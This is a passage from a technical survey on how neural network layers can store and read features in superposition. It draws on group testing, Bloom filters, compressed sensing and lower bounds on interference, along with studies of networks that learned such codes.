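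*Algorithms for Threshold Group Testing* (Coja-Oghlan, van der Hofstad and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time decoder that needs the same number of pools, using a spatially coupled code. An earlier decoder, from *Efficiently Decodable Non-Adaptive Threshold Group Testing* (Bui, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2017), has a running time that doesn't grow in proportion to m, but it needs far more pools. For guarantees with a fixed threshold, van der Hofstad and colleagues cite a worst-case upper bound of O(k² log(m/k)), so a threshold doesn't remove the extra factor of k in the worst case.

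The neurons in a real layer have different biases. *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* (Tran, McMorrow and Scarlett, 2026) covers this case by letting each pool have its own threshold. With no limit on the thresholds, its design reaches the counting bound whenever k grows like m^θ for a fixed θ below 1. The design first finds nearly all the active features with ordinary pools. It then repeats a small number of other pools at several thresholds to count the active features in each, subtracts those already found, and identifies the rest. No efficient decoder is known for the first step with this few pools. The counting bound applies to any test with two possible results, so no choice of thresholds can improve on it.

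These results assume a precise threshold. Peter Damaschke, who introduced the problem in 2006, also considered pools whose result is unpredictable when the number of active features in the pool is one of g consecutive values. Exact recovery is then impossible, but a decoder can still find the active set with at most g false positives and g missed features. A layer with noise near its neurons' thresholds would face a similar limit.

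### Later pools that depend on earlier results

Adaptive testing removes the extra factor of k even from worst-case guarantees. To find 20 infected people in a million, a tester can divide everyone into 20 groups of 50,000 and test each group. When a group is positive, the tester tests half of it. If that half is negative, an infected person must be in the other half. The tester keeps halving whichever half must contain an infected person, and 16 halvings are enough to find one. The tester then removes that person, tests the rest of the group again, and continues until the group is negative.

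Each infected person accounts for one positive test of a whole group and up to 16 tests of halves. Each group also needs a final negative test. The total is at most 20 × 17 + 20 = 360 tests, and the method finds any set of 20 infected people without error. The best non-adaptive code described earlier for the same guarantee has 3,721 neurons. Schemes limited to a few rounds need more than 360 tests. With r rounds, the number is about rk(m/k)^(1/r), which is 8,900 for Dorfman's two-round scheme and about 2,200 for three rounds.

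Successive layers of a network resemble successive rounds of testing, since each layer's outputs depend on the previous layer's. But every new pool uses the original blood samples, whereas a second layer usually receives only the first layer's activation vector. Adding layers can then make the decoder more powerful, but no later layer can distinguish two active sets that a narrow first layer mapped to the same vector.

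A network's weights are also the same for every input. The halving procedure runs a few hundred tests, but which ones depends on earlier results. Even before any retesting, there are a million different pools it might test. A layer of fixed pools covering all of them would have as many neurons as features, so superposition would not reduce the number of neurons.

### Active sets that aren't random

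Typical-case results usually assume that all sets of k features are equally likely, which isn't true in text. For example, a report on a football match is likely to activate features for teams, players and scores together.

The ek ln m bound for elimination doesn't depend on this assumption. Its proof fixes an active set and averages over random codes. Aldridge and colleagues point out that the bound therefore still holds when some sets are more likely than others, as long as their size stays close to k. For random directions, Edmonds's bound on typical interference still holds when features are correlated, for the same reason. Both bounds require codewords that don't depend on which features occur together. Training doesn't guarantee this, and it could make the overlaps between related features smaller or larger than they would be by chance.

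Correlation also makes some sets recur often, and a code that misreads one of them makes the same mistake every time. A 1% error rate averaged over random codes could therefore mean that one code reads every common set correctly while another always fails on a particular topic.

Even a worst-case guarantee takes fewer tests when the sets that can occur are known. *Group Testing on General Set-Systems* (2022) shows that O(k log N) non-adaptive tests are enough when the infected set belongs to a known family of N sets. Suppose a layer must correctly read a trillion particular active sets, each with at most 20 of a million features. A union bound over the trillion sets and million features shows that some code with 2,289 neurons reads all of these sets without error. Covering every possible set by the same method took about 13,700 neurons. The smaller code is not guaranteed to read sets outside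 the trillion correctly.

Clustering reduces the amount of information to store. Nikolopoulos and colleagues, whose work Aldridge and colleagues summarise, studied infections that spread within households or offices. Features can cluster similarly. Suppose there are 100,000 topics with ten features each, and the 20 active features consist of five from each of four topics. The counting bound then falls from 338 bits to 94. An adaptive scheme that first finds the four topics and then tests their features one by one takes about 102 tests on average, which is close to the bound. However, the scheme needs a second round of tests, which a layer with fixed weights doesn't have.

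If features are independent but some are more common than others, the lower bound on the number of on/off neurons is the entropy of the active set, the average number of bits needed to specify it. Adaptive tests can approach this bound under suitable conditions. Less is known about non-adaptive tests. When the features fall into a few large groups and those in the same group share an activation probability, a separate code for each group reaches the bound if the active features are sparse enough. For general probabilities, the number of tests needed by the best design that Aldridge and colleagues describe can exceed the entropy by a factor of order log m.

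## Bloom filters: accepting a known rate of false positives

In 1970 the computer scientist Burton Bloom described a way to store a set of items in very little memory by accepting a small share of wrong answers. His example was a program that hyphenates words from a 500,000-word dictionary. Simple rules handle 90% of the words, and the program has to fetch patterns for the other 50,000 from a slow disk. If it keeps a compact record of those 50,000 in fast memory, it can skip the disk for nearly all the simple words. When the record wrongly includes a simple word, the only consequence is one unnecessary disk access.

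The record, now known as a Bloom filter, is a row of n bits that all start at 0. It uses w hash functions, fixed rules that each map every possible item to a position in the row, spreading the items as evenly as random choice would. To add an item, the program computes its w positions and sets those bits to 1. To check an item, it computes the positions again and reports the item as present only if all w bits are 1. It therefore always reports an item in the set as present, and it reports any other item as present only if the stored items happen to have set all of that item's bits.

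Each of Mooers's notched cards works like a small 40-bit Bloom filter in which each subject has four positions. In a neural network layer, the n neurons are the bits, the k active features are the stored items, and a feature's codeword is its set of w positions.

### The false-positive rate

A single hash misses a given bit with probability 1 − 1/n. Storing k items takes wk hashes, so the bit is still 0 afterwards with probability (1 − 1/n)^(wk), or about e^(−wk/n). An item outside the set passes if all w of its bits are 1, which has probability

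ε ≈ (1 − e^(−wk/n))^w.

A larger w means that each check looks at more bits, but it also fills the row faster. Guerrieri and Jin (2006), in *Bloom filters and Hashing*, find the best value with calculus, and symmetry gives the same answer. Let p be the share of bits that are still 0. Then w = −(n/k) ln p, and

ln ε = −(n/k) × ln p × ln(1 − p).

Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the product of the two logarithms unchanged, and the product is largest at p = 1/2. The filter therefore works best when half its bits are on, as Mooers calculated for his cards. The best number of hashes is w = (n/k) ln 2, which makes the error rate 2^(−w), or about 0.6185^(n/k). For a 40-position card with seven subjects, the formula gives w = 3.96, and Mooers used four.

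Solving for the width gives

n = k log₂(1/ε) / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 k log₂(1/ε).

A 1% false-positive rate requires about 9.6 bits per item and seven hash functions. Bloom's 50,000 words would fit in about 479,000 bits, or 60 kilobytes. The filter's size doesn't depend on how long the words are or how many other words exist.

### The least storage for a given error rate

Guerrieri and Jin also give a lower bound for any scheme that never misses a stored item. Suppose there are m possible items. Each state of the n bits has a fixed list of items for which the answer is yes. If a state represents a set of k items with an error rate of at most ε, its list contains those k items and at most ε(m − k) others. The state can represent only sets of k items drawn from this list. Between them, the 2ⁿ states must represent all (m choose k) sets, so

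2ⁿ × (k + ε(m − k) choose k) ≥ (m choose k).

When the lists are much longer than k, this is about k log₂(1/ε) bits. Each stored item needs log₂(1/ε) bits because the scheme must narrow it down to a fraction ε of all possibilities. A Bloom filter uses 44% more. For 20 items out of a million and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the lower bound is 199 bits and a Bloom filter needs 288.

Other designs come closer to the bound. A fingerprint filter hashes each item to one of k/ε values and records which values occur. An item outside the set matches one of the k recorded values with probability at most ε. For small ε, the record takes about k log₂(1/ε) + 1.44k bits, which is 1.44 bits per item above the bound, however low the error rate. *Fingerprint Filters Are Optimal* (Kuszmaul, Liang and Zhou, 2025) proves a matching lower bound for filters that allow both insertions and deletions.

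The Bloom filter has an advantage in a neural network because the network can read it with one ReLU neuron per feature. To read a compressed list of fingerprints, the network would first have to decode it, which generally takes more than one weighted sum and a threshold.

### Checking every feature at once

A program usually checks a Bloom filter for one item at a time. Checking it for all m features is the same as running the elimination decoder of group testing, because each check rules out a feature if any of its neurons is off.

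For one expected false positive among a million features, ε is 1 in a million. With 20 active features, the formula gives 575 neurons, the same number found earlier for codewords of exactly 20 neurons. The earlier random code needed 751 for the same error rate because its codewords varied in size, and the smaller ones caused most of the false positives. The average codeword had 36 neurons, but a typical false positive was a feature with only about 23.

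In this example, k log₂(1/ε) is 399 bits, which can't be a valid lower bound because 338 bits are enough to identify the active set exactly. The approximation fails because, with one false positive allowed, each state's list has only 21 features, barely more than k. The exact inequality gives 334 bits, so allowing one false positive saves almost no storage in principle. The Bloom filter needs 575 neurons, 70% more than exact storage, because its readout is so simple.

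The false positive rate also depends on how the hash functions choose positions. Guerrieri and Jin describe a shortcut that computes all w positions from two hashes, h₁ and h₂. It divides the row into blocks of p bits, where p is a prime, and uses position h₁ + i × h₂ (mod p) in block i. These codewords are the straight lines of Kautz and Singleton's polynomial code. With 20 blocks of 29 neurons, there are only 29² = 841 different lines. If a million features shared them, each active feature would cause about 1,200 false positives. The shortcut works well only when p² is much larger than k/ε. Polynomials of degree 4 would give every feature its own codeword on the same 580 neurons.

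If k stays at 20, doubling the number of features adds only 29 neurons, so 1,150 neurons are enough for a trillion features with one expected false positive. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, cite Bloom filters as an example of this compact storage, which they call passive representation. They prove that computing new features, by contrast, requires the number of neurons to grow faster than the square root of the number of outputs. Their figure of O(log m) neurons for storage treats k as fixed, but the width of a Bloom filter also grows in proportion to k.

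### Saturation

A layer has the same width for every input, but some inputs activate more features than others. The table shows how many false positives the formula predicts among a million features on 575 neurons.

| Neurons per feature | 20 active | 40 active | 80 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3,300 | 279,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 57,000 |
| 5 | 104 | 2,200 | 32,000 |

With 20 neurons per feature, 20 active features turn on half the layer, and 40 turn on three-quarters of it. At 40, an inactive feature is read as active with probability about 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, so the readout finds all 40 active features but also returns about 3,300 inactive ones. With 80 active, 94% of the neurons are on, and more than a quarter of all features are read as active.

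Smaller codewords saturate more slowly but cause more errors on inputs with few active features. No row of the table is best in every column, so the right code depends on how much the number of active features varies. To keep the expected number of false positives at one, the layer would need 1,150 neurons for 40 active features and 2,300 for 80.

The readout is guaranteed to find every active feature only if the neurons are reliable. In the 575-neuron code, about 35,000 features use each neuron. If one neuron fails to turn on, the readout misses every active feature that uses it. Accepting a feature when at least 19 of its 20 neurons are on would prevent these misses, but with 20 features active it would raise the expected number of false positives from one to about 20.

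### A network that learned a Bloom filter

In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Alex Gibson (2026) found that training can produce this kind of code. The experiment concerns the output of a language model. A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, then converts the scores to probabilities. If the vocabulary has more tokens than the final activation vector has entries, the model can't choose all the scores independently.

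Basri and Jacobs (2026) showed in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that the model can still get the probabilities of the few most likely tokens right. According to Gibson, they prove this by inverting a matrix, different for each set of tokens, to find a suitable activation vector. Gibson thought a trained network was unlikely to work that way, and set out to see what a small network would learn.

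Each training example had k tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, each with a random positive weight. The network received the weighted sum of the tokens' codewords. It had to give each of the k tokens a probability of 1/k and every other token zero, whatever the weights were. It had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and added that layer's output to its input before computing the logits. The vocabulary had many more tokens than the activation vector had dimensions.

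Gibson first designed a solution by hand. Each token gets a random set of w positions, with a 1 at each of them and 0 elsewhere. In the weighted sum, every position that belongs to at least one of the k tokens has a positive value, but the values differ because the weights do and because some codewords overlap. The hidden layer has one neuron per position, and it replaces the value x with

x − ReLU(x − c),

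where c is no larger than the smallest weight. Zero stays at zero, and every value of at least c becomes c. With c = 1, for example, 1, 1.7 and 2.7 all become 1. The result is the union of the codewords. Neurons that add can therefore behave like the on/off neurons of a Bloom filter, at a cost of one hidden neuron per position, and graded features cause no trouble as long as none is weaker than c.

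Each token's logit is then the sum of the values at its positions, which is highest when all those positions are on. Large enough output weights split almost all the probability equally among the tokens with the highest logit, including any false positives.

The trained network gave nearly all the probability to the correct tokens, and its weights looked much like the design. The weights from tokens to hidden neurons fell into two separate clusters, so each token had a nearly binary codeword, and the pattern looked random. The weights from hidden neurons to logits also fell into two clusters, and the large negative ones linked exactly the same pairs of tokens and neurons as the large positive input weights, as expected if the hidden layer subtracts the excess.

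Gibson then checked whether the network made errors like a Bloom filter's. On random sets of tokens, the total probability of the correct ones was either close to 1 or, in rare cases, clearly lower, with a gap in between. In one of the rare cases that Gibson examined, a single extra token received about as much probability as each correct one. The codewords of the correct tokens covered the extra token's codeword. Tokens with one uncovered position received much smaller, nearly equal probabilities. In a larger sample, no token with an uncovered position received a probability above a set threshold.

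The activations matched the design too. Values within the union varied widely before the hidden layer, clustering by how many codewords overlapped at a position, but lay in a narrow range after it. The network also worked on more tokens than it had trained on, which is consistent with the gradual saturation of a Bloom filter.

Overlap between codewords generally causes interference, but Gibson points out that when the codewords of the active tokens overlap with each other, false positives become less likely because fewer positions are on. In the 575-neuron example, having 300 neurons on instead of the usual 288 more than doubles the false-positive rate.

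In the hand-built design, the chance of an error falls exponentially as the width n grows. With random directions and a linear readout, the squared interference falls only as 1/n. The Bloom filter usually gives the exact answer but is occasionally quite wrong, while the linear readout nearly always has a small error.

The evidence that the network learned a Bloom filter is good, but Gibson's account of the mechanism is incomplete. It doesn't explain how the network made the correct tokens' probabilities so nearly equal, and logits estimated from the weights suggest worse performance than the network achieved. Gibson also left open how the density of the learned codewords compares with the Bloom optimum, and that comparison would be a more demanding test of the match. The training sets were uniformly random, unlike the likely next words in a text. Gibson stresses that there is no evidence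 that large language models use this method.

Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, looked for Bloom filters in actual language models, though for a different task. The study examined attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier tokens, in three sizes of GPT-2 and in the small model Pythia-160M. Some heads appear to test whether the current token has occurred before. In one of them, the false-positive rate rises with the number of distinct tokens much as a Bloom filter's does.

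Two other heads had false-positive rates of at most 4% with 180 distinct tokens in the context, although each head works with vectors of only 64 numbers. A 64-bit Bloom filter with 180 items would wrongly accept about 94% of absent items, even with a single hash. These two heads are therefore not Bloom filters of that size. An attention head can compare the current token with each earlier token separately, so it doesn't need to compress the earlier tokens into one vector.

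## Reading features with one fixed linear map

The codes for on/off neurons record only whether each neuron has any active feature. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, and in most theories of how language models store features, the activation vector is instead a sum of real-valued codewords, each multiplied by its feature's value. Garg and colleagues call this linear representation. The number of neurons needed to recover the values from the sum depends mostly on the decoder.

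### Recovery by optimisation

Compressed sensing uses a decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input. The standard decoder, basis pursuit, finds the list of m feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activation vector. The three codewords 120 degrees apart in the earlier example sum to zero, so the vector (1, 0) could come from A at strength 1 + t together with B and C at strength t, for any t. The sum of absolute values, |1 + t| + 2|t|, is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit correctly returns A alone. In 2006 Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho showed that O(k log(m/k)) neurons are enough for basis pursuit to recover every list with at most k nonzero values exactly, provided the codewords are suitable, as random ones usually are.

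Basis pursuit solves a new problem in m unknowns for each input, so it is poorly suited to the next layer of a network, whose neurons use fixed weights.

Several layers together could do more than one linear map, for example by running an iterative decoder. Such a decoder starts with rough estimates of the features, computes the activation vector they would produce, and uses the difference from the real one to correct them. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can do this. But the simplest version keeps a separate estimate for every feature, and a layer with fewer neurons than features has no room for that. Nobody knows how far language models rely on such decoding.

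### Representation vectors and probe vectors

Garg and colleagues give each feature two vectors. Its representation vector aᵢ is what the feature adds to the activations, and its probe vector bᵢ holds the weights of its readout. If the features have values z₁, …, zₘ, the activation vector is the sum of all the zⱼaⱼ, and the readout of feature i is

zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + the sum of zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over all other features j,

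where ⟨b, a⟩ is the dot product. The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. Garg and colleagues require every readout to be within ε of the true value, for every list of values between −1 and 1 with at most k nonzero. The vectors must be the same for all inputs.

A feature's probe need not equal its representation vector. Suppose two neurons represent "cat" by (1, 0) and "happy" by (0.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" with its own representation vector would also pick up 0.6 of "happy". The probe (1, −0.75) picks up all of "cat" and none of "happy", and (0, 1.25) does the reverse. Each probe must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but those vectors need not be nearly perpendicular to each other.

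The representation vectors of different features can even point in almost the same direction. We can add two neurons to any code in which each feature's representation and probe are the same vector of length 1. Every representation vector gets a 3 on the first new neuron and a 0 on the second, and every probe gets a 0 on the first and a 3 on the second. The new entries add nothing to the dot product of a probe and a representation vector, so all the readouts stay the same. Any two representation vectors now have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, as do any two probes, while a feature's own two vectors have a similarity of only 0.1. Garg and colleagues prove the general result with a similar construction. They also show that it depends on long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to 1 and the error is small, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide, and the vectors of different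 features must be nearly perpendicular.

The same distinction applies to sparse autoencoders, whose encoder and decoder hold separate vectors for each feature.

### An upper bound from nearly perpendicular vectors

The simplest way to get an upper bound is to use one vector of length 1 for both purposes. As before, k active features can shift a readout by at most k times the largest overlap μ, so overlaps below ε/k keep the shift below ε.

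Random vectors have overlaps this small if the layer is wide enough. Set each entry to +1/√n or −1/√n by tossing a coin. The dot product of two such vectors is the average of n random signs, and by Hoeffding's inequality it exceeds μ in absolute value with probability at most 2e^(−nμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is at most m²e^(−nμ²/2). Setting μ = ε/k and requiring this chance to be at most δ gives

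n = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)),

which is O(k² log m) for a fixed error. With k and ε fixed, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width.

An error below 1/2 is just enough to tell a fully active feature from an inactive one. With a million features, 20 of them active, and a 1% chance that the random draw fails, the formula gives about 103,000 neurons.

This kind of bound predates its use for neural networks. In *On Deterministic Sketching and Streaming for Sparse Recovery and Norm Estimation*, Nelson, Nguyễn and Woodruff (2012) used the same readout to estimate how often any record occurs in a large database from a short summary of it. They showed that the error is at most μ times the total strength of the other features, so the values don't have to be strictly sparse. For example, the bound is the same for a thousand other features at strength 0.02 as for 20 at full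 strength.

Nelson and colleagues also build suitable vectors from Reed–Solomon codes, whose codewords list the values of polynomials. Kautz and Singleton used the same polynomials for disjunct codes, and here too such codes do much better than random vectors at practical sizes. For example, there are 101³, or about 1.03 million, polynomials of degree at most 2 over the field of 101 elements, and each can represent one feature. The layer has 81 blocks of 101 neurons, one block for each of 81 inputs to the polynomials. In each block, a feature's vector has an entry of 1/9 at the neuron matching its polynomial's value on that input and zeros elsewhere, so the vector has length 1. Two different polynomials agree on at most two inputs, so their vectors overlap by at most 2/81, and twenty active features cause an error of at most 40/81, or 0.494. This code uses 8,181 neurons, about a twelfth as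 many as the random construction.

### The floor on average interference

When there are more features than neurons, no choice of vectors removes all the interference. The dot products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ form an m × m matrix with the signals on the diagonal and the interference everywhere else. Each probe is scaled so that its signal is 1. Because the vectors have only n entries, the matrix has rank at most n, meaning that at most n of its rows are linearly independent.

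By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the entries of a matrix of rank at most n have squares that add up to at least T²/n, where T is the sum of its diagonal. Here T = m, and the diagonal contributes m to the sum of squares. The squared interference therefore adds up to at least m²/n − m. Dividing by the m(m − 1) off-diagonal entries gives a floor on the average squared interference:

(m − n) / (n(m − 1)).

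For three features on two neurons the floor is 1/4, so the overlaps of −0.5 in the earlier example are as small as they can be on average. When m is much larger than n, the floor is about 1/n. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves the floor for any representation and probe vectors. The special case where the two are equal goes back to Lloyd Welch in 1974.

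Dividing every probe by ten divides both the interference and the signal by ten. Shi and colleagues describe a related effect when a linear readout minimises the total squared error. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and equal variance, and the code spreads them evenly over the layer. The best readout then shrinks every feature to n/m of its value. With a million features on 10,000 neurons, each comes out at 1% of its true strength. The total error is a hundredth of what it would be with full-strength signals, but only 1% less than from guessing zero for every feature.

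The floor rules out exact linear recovery of graded values when all m features can vary, even if only one is active at a time. It still allows exact recovery of on/off features, because a threshold can remove small errors. The 49-neuron code for 343 features has plenty of interference, but a weighted sum followed by a threshold reads any three active features correctly.

Reaching the floor doesn't show that a code is good, either. Borobia and colleagues describe a layer that assigns each of n perpendicular directions to several features. Its average squared interference is exactly at the floor, since most pairs don't interfere at all, but no decoder can tell which of the features sharing a direction is active. They also tested seven random codes, which all came within 0.05% of the floor with the best probes for each code. So a trained network that comes close to the floor hasn't necessarily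 learned anything about arranging features.

### The lower bound

The floor also shows why pairwise overlaps can't give a much better upper bound. If representation and probe vectors are equal, some pair must overlap by about 1/√n, so keeping all overlaps below ε/k takes about k²/ε² neurons, or 1,600 in the running example. Shi and colleagues note that this limits only one method of proof. A code could have a few larger overlaps and still allow every input to be read accurately, and letting the probes differ from the representation vectors gives more freedom. To prove a general lower bound, one has to show that at least k features push some probe in the same direction. Garg and colleagues do this in four steps.

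The first is a theorem about matrices that resemble the identity. In an r × r matrix, let every diagonal entry be 1 and every other entry at most η in absolute value, with η between 1/√r and 1/2. Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, shows that the rank is at least a constant times

log r / (η² log(1/η)).

The argument behind the floor gives a rank of at least r/(1 + (r − 1)η²), which never exceeds 1/η². To get the logarithms into the bound, Alon raises every entry to a power p. The diagonal stays at 1 and the other entries shrink to at most ηᵖ. Once ηᵖ is below 1/√r, the same argument shows that the new matrix has rank above r/2. But if the original matrix had rank d, the new one has rank at most (d + p − 1 choose p). This binomial coefficient must therefore exceed r/2, so d cannot be too small.

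The second step applies the theorem to the rows and columns of any r = m/(4k + 1) features, because applying it to the whole interference matrix would only show that one pair of features interferes strongly. The smaller matrix still has rank at most n, and its diagonal entries are within ε of 1, which changes only the constants. If n is below Alon's bound for η of about ε/k, one of the off-diagonal entries must be larger than ε/k, so every group of r features contains a pair that interferes strongly.

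These pairs define a graph with a point for each feature and a line between each such pair. Any r points include at least one joined pair. By Turán's theorem, the sparsest graph with this property divides the points into r − 1 clusters of nearly equal size and joins every pair within a cluster, which takes at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines. Each line corresponds to at least one large entry in the matrix, so a row has on average at least m/(2r) − 1/2 = 2k large entries. Some probe therefore picks up strong interference from at least 2k features.

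Finally, at least k of those 2k entries have the same sign, by the pigeonhole principle. Turn on those k features at full strength and leave the probe's own feature off. Each adds more than ε/k in the same direction, so the readout is wrong by more than ε. A layer that meets the requirement must therefore have

Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k))

neurons for a fixed ε. The theorem applies when ε is above about 2.24k^1.5/√m, which is 0.2 for a million features with 20 active.

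The bound is weak at that size. With an error of 1/2, the floor argument alone proves that the layer needs at least 388 neurons, and raising the entries to a power improves on this only from about 13 million features. The polynomial code uses 8,181 neurons, so the true minimum could be anywhere from 388 to 8,181.

### Adding a bias and a ReLU

For on/off features, a neuron in the next layer only needs its weighted sum to exceed a threshold t, and so its output to be positive, exactly when the feature is active. This is easier than reproducing the feature's value, but Garg and colleagues prove that it has a lower bound of the same form when k is below √m.

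The proof changes only at the end. We can scale the probe so that its own feature contributes 1. The threshold t must then be below 1, because the neuron must detect the feature when it is alone, and at least 0, because an empty input must not trigger the neuron. Suppose the earlier steps find k other features that each contribute more than 1/(k − 1) in absolute value, all with the same sign. If the sign is positive, turning on only these k features pushes the sum above 1 and causes a false positive. If it is negative, turning on k − 1 of them along with the probe's own feature pulls the sum below 0, and the neuron misses the feature.

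The result covers ReLU and any other activation function that never decreases, because such a function can't reverse the order of two weighted sums. It doesn't cover two-layer decoders, which Garg and colleagues leave as an open problem.

A nonlinearity can still greatly improve average accuracy. Shi and colleagues consider two independent on/off features that share one neuron with codewords 1 and −1. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Two ReLUs, one for each sign, are wrong only when both features are on, so they explain nearly all of the variance when the features are rare.

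The polynomial codes also show how much easier it can be to read on/off features than graded values. A weighted sum and a threshold work for the earlier 3,721-neuron code as they do for the 49-neuron code, so they can read a million on/off features from it without error even if its neurons add their inputs. Reading graded values with an error below 1/2 took 8,181 neurons.

### The resemblance to disjunct codes

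The lower bound for linear readouts has almost the same form as D'yachkov and Rykov's bound of Ω(k² log m / log k) for disjunct codes. In both problems, random codes achieve O(k² log m), so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about log k.

The constructions can use the same codewords. If every codeword has w neurons and any two share at most s, the code is k-disjunct when w is above ks. Scaled to length 1, these codewords also give linear readouts with an error below ε when w is above ks/ε. So a code with w above 2ks, which meets the overlap condition for 2k active features, also gives linear readouts of k graded features to within 1/2.

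The lower bounds have no similar link, and for now their resemblance is only an analogy. Garg and colleagues don't mention disjunct codes, and Alon's survey applies the rank theorem to several problems about codes and families of sets but not to this one. The proofs are also quite different, since Füredi counts groups of neurons and Garg and colleagues bound the rank of a matrix. Neither theorem directly implies the other. A general disjunct code guarantees only that some neuron in each inactive feature's codeword stays off. When several active features share a neuron, a sum counts them all, so it may still exceed the threshold. Conversely, codes for sums can have negative entries, which have no counterpart in a union.

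### One active set at a time

Vompa argues that a guarantee for every possible active set is stricter than a network needs, since it processes one input at a time. Vompa therefore fixes the set of active features first and then draws the feature directions at random. The values can follow any distribution between −1 and 1 that doesn't depend on the directions. The k overlaps with a given probe now have random signs and mostly cancel. Their weighted sum has a variance of at most k/n, and it exceeds ε in absolute value with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/(2k)). A union bound over the m features shows that every readout is within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

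n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

This is O(k log m). For a million features with 20 active, an error of 1/2 and a 1% chance of failure, it comes to about 3,060 neurons. The worst-case formula gave about 34 times as many. The cancellation accounts for a factor of 20 in that difference, and the rest comes from covering a million features instead of 500 billion pairs.

| One million features, 20 active, error below 1/2 | Neurons |
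|---|---|
| Every active set, any fixed linear readout | at least 388 |
| Every active set, polynomial code | 8,181 are enough |
| Every active set, random directions | about 103,000 are enough |
| One fixed active set, random directions, 99% success | about 3,060 are enough |

Vompa also ran 40,000 trials for each of many combinations of feature and neuron counts, up to 4,096 features and 512 neurons. When failures were rare, a normal approximation predicted their frequency well. For the running example, the same approximation gives about 2,600 neurons, so the formula only slightly overestimates the number needed. Noise in the activations uses up part of the permitted error, which leaves less for interference.

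The contrast between k² and k was already known in hyperdimensional computing, which represents data by long random vectors and combines them with simple operations such as addition. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) store a set as the sum of its members' vectors. To test whether an item is in the set, they compare the dot product of the sum and the item's vector with half that vector's squared length. They prove that O(k² log m) entries are enough to read all sets of up to k members, and O(k log m) for any one set chosen in advance. Vompa cites their result and extends it to graded values and noise. Thomas and colleagues also find that the sums need little precision. When the vectors consist of 1s and −1s, limiting each entry of the sum to a range of order √k barely reduces accuracy.

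For on/off features, a Bloom filter reaches the same 99% success rate with about 770 neurons, but it needs neurons that compute a union, and it discards the features' strengths.

With 3,060 neurons and random directions, the readout still fails badly for some sets of active features. Two features typically overlap by about 0.018, but among a million features, the 20 that overlap most with a given feature's probe have overlaps of about 0.08 each. If those 20 are active and the given feature is not, its readout is still about 1.6. Such sets are extremely rare if the active features are chosen independently of the directions. Nelson and colleagues warn that guarantees of this kind can break down when later inputs depend on earlier readouts from the same code, because those inputs are then no longer independent of the code. In a trained network, too, the directions may depend on which features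 occur together.

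## Computing every pairwise AND in one layer

The readouts described so far recover features that a layer already holds, but a network must also compute new ones. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case. The input has m on/off features, of which at most k are active, and one layer of ReLU neurons must make the AND of every pair readable. A pair's AND is readable if some fixed weighted sum of the neurons' outputs is within ε of 1 when both features are on and within ε of 0 otherwise.

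With one neuron per pair, a million features would take 500 billion neurons, and the aim is to use far fewer. The neuron count leaves out the 500 billion weighted sums, one per pair. *Compressed Computation* (2025) treats these sums as a stand-in for later layers that need many of the ANDs, and points out that including them makes the network effectively two layers deep.

### Neurons shared between pairs

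Suppose first that each feature has its own input neuron, so that only the ANDs are in superposition. Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. A neuron with c active features in its subset outputs c − 1 if c is at least 2, and 0 otherwise. To read A AND B, they average the outputs of all neurons connected to both A and B.

If A and B are both on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If not, some may still fire because of other active features in their subsets. These false positives are uncommon when few features are active, and averaging over many neurons reduces their effect.

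A small example uses a regular design instead of random subsets. It has eight features, A to H, and 14 neurons with four features each: ABCD, ABEF, ABGH, ACEG, ACFH, ADEH, ADFG, BCEH, BCFG, BDEG, BDFH, CDEF, CDGH and EFGH. Each of the 28 pairs of features shares three neurons, and each of the other six features belongs to exactly one of those three. The table shows the readout of A AND B.

| Active features | ABCD | ABEF | ABGH | Average |
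|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| A, C, E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| A, C, E, G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When A and C are on, the neuron ABCD fires although B is off, which raises the average to 1/3. With at most three active features, the average is at most 2/3 for a false AND and at least 1 for a true one, so a threshold of 5/6 gets all 28 ANDs right. In the last row, four active features make all three neurons fire, and the readout wrongly gives A AND B as true.

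### A polylogarithmic width

Hänni and colleagues prove that, for fixed k and large m, a layer of width n of order log⁸ m / ε² can compute every pairwise AND of m features with error at most ε, on every input with at most k active features. They include each feature in each neuron with probability p = log² m / √n. Each pair of features then shares about np² = log⁴ m neurons, so it is very unlikely that any pair shares none. Each other active feature belongs to only a small fraction of a pair's shared neurons, and the resulting error is at most of order log⁴ m / √n. Setting this equal to ε gives the width.

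The number of ANDs grows like m², so for very large m the layer needs far fewer neurons than there are ANDs. But Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million features, or 25,000 neurons per feature. It doesn't fall below m until there are about 13 trillion features. The theorem leaves out constant factors and its proof isn't optimised to keep the width small, so the formula is a poor guide to the width a real layer would need.

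### Codes for two features against k others

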